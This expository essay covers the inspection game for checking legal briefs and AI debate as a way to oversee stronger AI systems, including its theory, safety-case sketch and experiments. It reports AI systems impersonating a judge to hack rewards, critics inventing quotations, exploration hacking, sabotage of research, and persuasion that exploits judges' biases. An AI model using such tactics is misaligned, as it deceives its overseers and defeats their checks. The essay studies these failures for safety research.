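In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction with 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. The participants earned money in a quiz. Then, over 30 rounds, some could steal from one another while others decided whether to pay for an inspection. A thief gained five points and, if caught, lost six under the mild punishment or 25 under the harsh one. An inspection cost five points and paid ten if it uncovered a theft. Half of the sessions started with the mild punishment and half with the harsh one.

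In theory, the harsher punishment should have reduced inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left thefts at 50 per cent. Inspections fell by less than that, and thefts fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they do not reason as strategically as the theory requires. Rauhut (2015) later ran an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, that raised the inspectors' rewards instead. Thefts fell, as predicted, but inspections increased, although the theory predicted no change.

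The later experiment supports rewarding the checker, and the earlier one suggests that penalties work better on real people than on the perfectly strategic players in the model. Lawyers may be more calculating than these participants, but few can know how often their opponents check. *Does Punishment Matter*, which rebuilt the game using findings mostly from Britain, also concluded that severity may affect offending, but that harsher punishment is a less certain remedy than incentives to obey the law.

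Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, defend penalties on different grounds. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium, so crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates either crime or obedience to the law. Crime is more likely to disappear when penalties are high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely when they are moderate.

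These simulations are weaker support for large fines than they may appear. Crime stays at zero in them because there are no criminals left to copy, but a real lawyer who is short of time can file an unchecked brief without ever having seen anyone else do it. The penalty also stopped having an effect in the simulations when inspectors were extremely rare compared with citizens.

Even rewarding the checker can backfire. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, studied a version of the model in which the inspector commits to a policy before the other side acts, and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations. The worked example shows how this might happen. If an opponent announced that she would check slightly more than 15 per cent of briefs, every producer would verify, and she would lose about $30 per brief on checks that found nothing. If she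 announced slightly less than 15 per cent, no producer would verify, and she would make about $120 per brief from the errors she caught. Opposing lawyers seldom announce such a policy, but an organisation funded by rewards for finding errors might prefer producers to stay careless.

### Repeated dealings, bad guesses and caution

The worked example covers a single encounter, but lawyers often meet again. A producer with a record of errors, such as Feldman in *Flycatcher*, should expect more checks, and opponents may miss more of the errors made by a producer with a clean record.

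Repetition also makes other rewards possible. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) ran an inspection experiment with employers and workers. When employers could reward or punish workers only after an inspection, rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well. When employers could also reward or punish without inspecting, rewards worked better. Courts have no obvious equivalent to these rewards, since a judge does not pay a lawyer for an accurate brief.

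The example also assumes that both sides know the costs and probabilities. In *Mata*, Schwartz in effect assumed that *e* was zero. If every producer made that mistake, 25 per cent of the briefs in the example would contain an error, and a $200 check would bring the opponent $1,000 on average. But she would have to know this to take advantage of it.

The example also assumes that the players are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains and losses. If a producer fears a ruinous penalty more than its average cost would suggest, the effect is the same as a larger *F*, which reduces checking but not errors. Caution on the opponent's side does more harm because it increases errors. Only one check in 25 pays off in equilibrium, so a client who dislikes gambling may treat a possible $5,000 as if it were $4,000. Errors would then rise to 6.25 per cent.

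### Training an AI checker

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied the inspection game to a pair of AI models. The solver answers a question, and the auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. Training rewards replace money. Agarwal and colleagues reach the same conclusion about penalties: punishing the solver more harshly can improve its answers but gives the auditor less reason to check them. In their version, penalising the auditor for false alarms also allows more bad answers, because it makes auditing less attractive.

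The rewards therefore changed during training. The solver, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor either wrote a test that it expected the program to fail or accepted the program. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well the solver and auditor had done on separate problems.

The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor in training, that share ended at about 60 per cent. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver gave a wrong program on 56.75 per cent, against 84 per cent for a model trained with a simple fixed reward. But the solver had also learned to decline more often, and it solved fewer of those problems than the other model. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version of the training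 only once. The experiment suggests that adjusting rewards can help, but it is not a direct test of Tsebelis's result because it did not vary the solver's penalty alone.

### When rivalry brings out the truth

The inspection game stops when the opponent finds an error. Researchers use related models to study whether a judge who hears from interested parties will learn the truth.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies people who can withhold information but whose statements the decision maker can verify. It finds that a single interested party may be enough for a good decision if the decision maker is well informed and suspicious. For example, an editor may know that a careful psychologist would say whether she had registered her plan in advance. If she doesn't say, the editor assumes she didn't register, so any author who did has a reason to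 say so. But this works only if the editor notices that the statement is missing. In Litvak's experiment, he deleted the statements about registration from one paper, and none of the AI reviewers noticed.

Rivalry can make up for a less informed or less suspicious decision maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then gains by correcting any mistake the decision maker is about to make. In *Dec*, neither side stood to gain by correcting the fake citations. Rivalry also fails if the party who would gain does not know the truth, as when Withers and the city of Aberdeen each overlooked the other's fake cases.

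In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) examined rivals who choose what evidence to produce, where anything that helps one hurts the other. Under most such preferences, the truth comes out in every equilibrium. The exceptions involve parties whose payoff rises in direct proportion to the judge's confidence in their case. New evidence may raise or lower that confidence, but on average it leaves it unchanged, so these parties expect to gain nothing by producing it. A party that wins everything or nothing, depending on whether the judge's confidence reaches a certain level, usually can gain by producing evidence.

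Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared two ways of settling a dispute. In an adversarial procedure, the parties present their cases to a neutral arbitrator, while in an inquisitorial one, which is closer to the continental European court tradition, the arbitrator investigates. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if nobody proves anything. If a party that probably had good evidence produces none, the arbitrator can count this against it.

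A party's silence is stronger evidence that there are no errors if the party looked for them. In the worked example, 5 per cent of briefs contain an error and opponents catch 12 per cent of those. If an opponent raises no objection, the chance that the brief contains an error falls only to 4.4 per cent. If the judge also knew that the opponent had checked the brief, it would fall to 1 per cent. A judge is therefore wrong to treat an opponent's silence as a sign that the citations are sound unless opponents routinely check them.

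*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), an earlier version of the paper, adds that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of improvements in the arbitrator's information. This is an argument for giving a self-represented litigant access to a legal database, though the model does not include the cost.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two partisans can be cheaper than hiring one neutral investigator. The employer cannot see how much effort goes into gathering evidence and can base pay only on the final decision. Suppose there are two sides to investigate, each search costs $200, and each has a 40 per cent chance of finding something. If the investigator finds evidence for only one side, the decision goes that way. If she finds evidence for both, it cancels out and nothing changes,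 as when she finds none.

Suppose a neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the decision changes. Searching one side gives her a 40 per cent chance of the bonus, and searching both gives her 48 per cent. Because the second search adds eight percentage points, the bonus has to be $2,500 to make that search worth $200 to her, and the average cost in bonuses is $1,200 per case. If two advocates each receive a bonus when their own side wins, searching gives each a 24 per cent chance of earning it. A bonus of about $833 is then enough to make each search worth $200, and the average cost for both advocates together is $400 per case.

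The saving arises only when a court or journal cannot pay directly for evidence. Anyone can confirm that a cited case does not exist, so a court or journal could pay for each reported fake, just as companies pay bug bounties for vulnerabilities. Advocates are more useful when the quality of the search is hard to measure, as with a disputed reading of a precedent. But they also have a reason to hide any evidence they find that helps the other side.

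Other models are less favourable to rivalry. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), an adversarial judge decides from each side's most favourable evidence, while an inquisitorial judge averages all the evidence. Neither method is always better, because the parties know more but the investigator is neutral. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) allows the parties to misrepresent evidence at a cost. This fits the case of a fabricated citation better than a model in which every statement is verifiable. Under this assumption, which procedure is better depends on the circumstances.

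*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains) finds that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party can investigate only as much as it can afford, so a state-run investigation may still be better overall. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) finds that letting each side attack the other's honesty leads to worse decisions, partly because both sides gather less information beforehand.

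### Experiments with mock trials

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known laboratory comparisons of the two procedures in the early 1970s. In one, students judged an assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Some had first read about similar cases that led them to expect guilt. All the students then heard the same facts, either from one neutral person or from two people who each presented one side. The expectation of guilt influenced students less when they heard two sides.

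In another experiment, law students acting as lawyers could buy facts about a case. When they worked as advocates, those whose early facts suggested their client would lose kept searching longer. This fits the inspection game, since they had more to gain from further evidence. But because the weaker side searched harder, the judge received a more balanced picture than the facts justified. An opposing lawyer who looks for faults only in the other side's brief may produce a similar distortion.

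*Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that participants in experiments invariably preferred adversarial procedure, whichever system their own country used. This preference does not show that the procedure finds more errors, and participants may simply value the chance to present their own case.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010), a study first published in 2000, participants acted out disputes in which one side knew a damaging fact. Either the judge or the parties controlled the questioning. The judge's questioning uncovered the hidden fact more often when the other side had no idea of it, but questioning by the parties did better when the other side had a clue.

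An opposing lawyer can detect a fabricated citation by looking up the case. Someone who reads a scientific paper without the code or the raw data may have no evidence that the experiment failed, so a strong motive to find the fault would not help her much.

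## AI debate: the method and the experiments

AI debate gives each of two AI systems a strong incentive to find faults in the other's answer. This helps only if the systems can find the faults and the judge can recognise them. Researchers have proved several results about when this is possible in principle, and have tested debate with people and AI models as judges.

### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, so one system gains what the other loses.

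The main purpose of these debates is training. Both systems can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at the board game Go. After each debate, training makes the winner's choices more likely. Once trained, the model can answer questions without debating, because false opening answers should have lost often enough for training to remove them. Human judges are expensive, so a developer could also train another model to predict their verdicts and use its predictions to decide most of the debates.

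The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they treat it as something to test in each setting.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the theory, gives an example from software. One AI system submits a large pull request, and a second looks for faults in it. The second claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The first traces the function on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right. The second objects to one step, claiming that a library function called there works differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that production runs another version of the library. A human judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the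 pull request.

Neither system mentions the thousands of other lines. If the second system had found a more obvious fault, it could have won more easily by raising that instead. The outcome of this one dispute is therefore some evidence about the whole pull request, as long as the second system is a good reviewer. Otherwise, the judge learns only about the library.

### What a judge can decide in theory

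Irving and colleagues also use mathematics to show how much a limited judge could decide this way. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose the first debater, Alice, counts 91 by mistake and answers 26. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater, Bob, picks the upper half. Alice splits that half in turn, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. This narrows the dispute to 76–100, then 89–100, 89–94, 89–91 and finally 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins.

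The judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up and then test whether one number was prime. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. A polynomial-time judge is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

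The proof treats a debate between Alice and Bob as a series of moves. If only Alice speaks, she needs a statement *x* that makes the judge *H* accept the answer to question *q*, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). If Bob can reply, her statement must succeed against every possible reply *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each extra turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE. A judge who hears one statement from a single AI system can decide only the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

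Optimal play is a demanding assumption because it means that neither debater ever misses a winning reply, however much computing power it takes to find one. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the obvious way to find out is to count the primes himself. The proof also replaces the human judge, who could misread a statement or get tired, with an algorithm that makes no such errors. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

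### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the method on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They encountered the obfuscated arguments problem, in which someone defending a wrong answer could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was false, but neither could say which step was wrong.

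Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could factor the number. If the honest debater says only that the argument contains an error somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

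Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a judge, who could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments. The dishonest debater starts with a reasonable-sounding claim that supports the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, then repeats this with other claims until there are enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

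If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A long honest argument looks much the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater insists that an error is unlikely, the other insists that there must be one, and the steps the judge checks are usually correct. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest expert may need a long argument to explain to a layperson something she knows from experience.

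Barnes and Christiano had dealt with other tricks by adding rules. Debaters used to make vague statements and reinterpret them later, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know which part of the argument was disputed. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate to a larger class of problems than PSPACE. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. In economic models of rival advocates, competition similarly fails when the side that would gain from the truth does not know it.

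### Two replies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. An honest opponent can then check every step and point to a wrong one, and the judge needs to look only at that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest case, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T* for a calculation of *T* steps. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. A developer training a model to write contracts could ask a person to judge the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. They also prove a version of the result for human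 judgements that vary at random.

The weakness is that someone has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short. For the pull request, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

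Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper with the pull request example, is meant to keep the argument short. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, but does not have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

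This changes who loses when neither side can find the flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give both dishonest steps low probabilities. To win, Alice would have to show that one of the probabilities was too low, but she doesn't know where the factors are either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this protocol, an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover has a stable argument made of claims it can solve. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with a comparable amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

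An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims all to be true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but at 99 per cent each it is only 37 per cent likely. People can seldom judge probabilities precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which errs on the side of caution but may make it of little use in fields where most good arguments are unstable. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one.

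An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for calculations that also rely on human judgement, in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge.

### The safety case sketch

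A developer would need more than a theorem to show that a model trained by debate was safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else the argument would require. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

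1. Training has brought the model close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training while the company uses the model keeps the error rate below a chosen limit.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

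The first claim has the largest gap, because a model could avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might never raise a counterargument that would help people catch the model in future. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues write that they do not yet know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater against a fixed copy of the other. If the fixed copy's reward hardly falls, the debaters probably had not been holding back strong arguments.

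The second claim requires a protocol that can withstand obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which in turn requires stability. They also need human judges who reliably reward correct answers to the small questions left at the end of a debate.

The fourth claim limits where a company could use the system. An error rate of 1 per cent would allow ten false results in 1,000, and a hostile system could choose the ten that did the most damage. In the sketch, the system therefore works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong case for safety along these lines, but they hope better techniques will make it possible.

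### Experiments where the judge lacks a text

Experiments on debate have mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. Irving and colleagues ran a small one in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels, the classifier was 88.9 per cent accurate when the debaters chose them and 59.4 per cent accurate without a debate.

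*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first successful test of debate in ordinary language. Nineteen people, most from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories. A judge who could not read the story had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge hears from one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

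Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the group of participants had changed, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. They found that in 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

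A few months later, stronger models gave a much better result on the same kind of question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 78 per cent after consultancy and 60 per cent with only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 48 per cent without help.

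In these experiments, a debater could lie about the story but could not fake a quotation, so judges had some evidence they could trust. The debaters also helped by picking out the passages that mattered. This resembles a dispute over a long contract or a large archive, which a person could understand given enough time. It differs from a dispute over material that the judge can read in full but still not follow.

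### Experiments where the judge lacks skill or knowledge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both situations across nine tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy in every task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so it is more useful to compare debate with a judge who answers the question alone.

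When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but the judges did better if they could read the article themselves. On mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 improved, the change for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Neither the debaters nor the judges in this experiment were specially trained for their roles.

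*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found larger gains with newer models and a different protocol. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, which is not assigned a side, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the first model chooses its own answer and defends it without a critic, which is a fairer test than the older version of consultancy.

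Adding the critic raised judges' scores, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it is plausible that a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and that a judge can use a better critic's knowledge only by checking its claims.

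Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one. These results fit poorly with the theory that debate gets most of its power from narrowing a dispute over many turns. Either these models did not narrow the dispute well, or the judges could already check the first objection and did not need further turns.

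In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people without specialist knowledge judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The debaters had no hidden text, but the judges could not verify quotations either, and had to decide which side's account of the facts to believe.

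The share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but did not rise after consultancy. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 90 judges, so 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. Some of the rise may be due to the group's unusually low starting accuracy. When the researchers combined judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, which suggests that several independent judges may be worth their cost. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other did not add to accuracy.

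AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which may have been chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 47.5 per cent, a drop that was almost certainly not due to chance. Hearing both sides can evidently make a very weak judge perform worse.

| Experiment | Judge | Judge's disadvantage | Before or without help | Consultancy | Debate |
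|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Could not read the story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Could not read the story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Could not read the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model | Could not read the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Little knowledge of the topic | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |
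| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Less capable than the debaters | 85% (debate), 84% (consultancy) | 77% | 79% |

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes the contest and has the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 per cent, and by as much as 27.5 per cent in some conditions. The method resembles the narrowing in Irving's original proposal, but without the reward for winning. However, the contest is meant to deal with systems that try to mislead the judge, and those systems would have less incentive to cooperate.

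### Training with debate

In most of these experiments, researchers had already trained models debate but did not train them further on the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model through debate, using competition-style mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both the solver, which wrote solutions, and the critic. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as the judge and decided whether each solution was correct. The solver earned a reward when the judge accepted a solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

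Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. The judge accepted more and more solutions, while the share of correct solutions fell from a peak of 72.6 per cent. With a critic, that share peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

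The difference in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more because a developer would use debate on problems without known answers, and so could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning trained them to attack those too. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. With the weaker judge, letting the solver reply helped, unlike the rebuttals in Elasky's experiment, perhaps because this judge could no longer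 check the critic's claims on its own.

The researchers think that a critic will usually learn to fool the judge unless something prevents it. They summarise a supporting experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge can recalculate a disputed step. A persuasive but false objection to a policy proposal or a research plan would be harder to dismiss.

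### Persuasion without truth

A system rewarded for convincing a judge will learn to persuade, which helps the judge only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. In Khan's experiment, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but the effect was weaker, especially in tasks without a hidden text.

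The AI debaters in those experiments may not have been very good at deceiving judges. In Michael and colleagues' sessions, human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13 per cent of the time. Developers train their models to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side weaker than it would be with a genuinely deceptive system.

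AI models have since become much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. We therefore can't assume that an expert human could match an AI's skill at persuasion. But a decision to donate has no correct answer, so the donation result can't show whether persuasion brings people closer to the truth. The study also did not test whether a judge can pick the right answer when an equally capable AI argues the other side, as in AI debate.

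Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come closer to testing this. They generated debates between two AI systems about who was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias in human judgement, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by making more of an early impression. Then 369 people each read one debate and chose a culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right.

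The rewritten speeches moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. All four kinds of manipulation seemed to help, but the experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any one of them. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

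The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out fallacies or object to padding in the rewritten speeches. This removed one of debate's main protections, and such replies might have cancelled some of the effect. But a model that trains against itself can also learn to use the same tricks on both sides, and the experiment did not test how well people judge those debates.

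## How far courts, peer review and code review resemble AI debate

Irving and colleagues compared AI debate with the courts when they proposed it. They considered legal argument an especially useful analogy because experts explain a subject to judges or juries who know nothing about it. They thought studying when this process reaches the truth would help people design debates. Peer review and code review also have a producer, a checker and someone who decides, but the checker is not a rival who benefits from the producer's mistakes.

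In the table, the columns for the three institutions describe what usually happens, and the last column describes how debate should work by design.

| | Lawsuit | Peer review | Code review | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the checker gain if the producer loses? | Usually, if the error affects the result | Little or nothing | Little or nothing, and a delay may hurt the checker too | Always |
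| Are the two equally able? | Often not, especially if one has no lawyer | Authors usually know the work better | Often, though the author knows the change better | Roughly, since both can be copies of one model |
| Do both see the same evidence? | The filings and the published law, but not each other's private files | Seldom, since the reviewer usually gets only the paper | Mostly, since both can read the code | Usually, though the judge may see less |
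| Who decides? | A judge or jury | An editor | Often the reviewer | A less capable person, or a model trained to predict that person's verdict |
| Must the producer answer an objection? | Yes, if the judge takes it up | Only to publish in that journal | Yes, to get the change accepted | Yes, or risk losing |
| What does a caught error cost the producer? | Anything from a correction to the whole case | A revision, a rejection or, rarely, a retraction | A revision | The debate, and with it a reward in training |

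### Rivals in court and in debate

A lawsuit most closely resembles AI debate, because two rivals address a neutral judge, who can concentrate on the points they dispute. But rivals in court often have very unequal resources. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. They propose having a model debate a copy of itself, but a court has no way to match the parties like this. If speaking first or second still gives an advantage, they suggest holding each debate in both orders or having both sides speak at once.

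Two equally able sides can still both miss a mistake. Two copies of a model will tend to make the same errors, so neither is likely to challenge the other's. Opposing lawyers may be less evenly matched, but they bring different experience and information to a case, so they may be less likely to make the same errors.

Lawyers also have to argue for whoever hired them. In the original version of AI debate, each system chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In many of the experiments, however, researchers tell one debater to argue for the wrong answer so they can test whether the honest debater wins. These experiments resemble a lawsuit more than the original proposal does.

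Debate also has a harsher rule for deciding who wins. Irving and colleagues think a debater should win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. This would make every statement worth checking. In *Dec*, the opposing lawyers had nothing to gain by looking up the two fake cases about the standard of review, but under this rule, exposing either one could have won them the appeal.

Such a victory would be unjust if the other client was in the right. Training can tolerate some unjust verdicts because a model learns from many debates and honesty only has to be rewarded on average, but a court has to treat each person fairly. Human judges may also find the rule unnatural. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to keep believing an emotionally powerful argument after the opponent has shown that a weaker one was misleading.

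They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A court would not allow the equivalent in a lawsuit, because attorney–client privilege prevents the other side from reading confidential communications between a lawyer and her client.

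### A single critic

Peer review and code review are closer to the experiments in which one critic comments on a solution. That may be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit. But their critic could examine the whole solution, whereas a peer reviewer seldom has the data or the code. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody shows the judge the coin. An argument between an author and a reviewer about whether an experiment took place has the same problem if there are no records to inspect. A code reviewer is much better placed because she can run the code.

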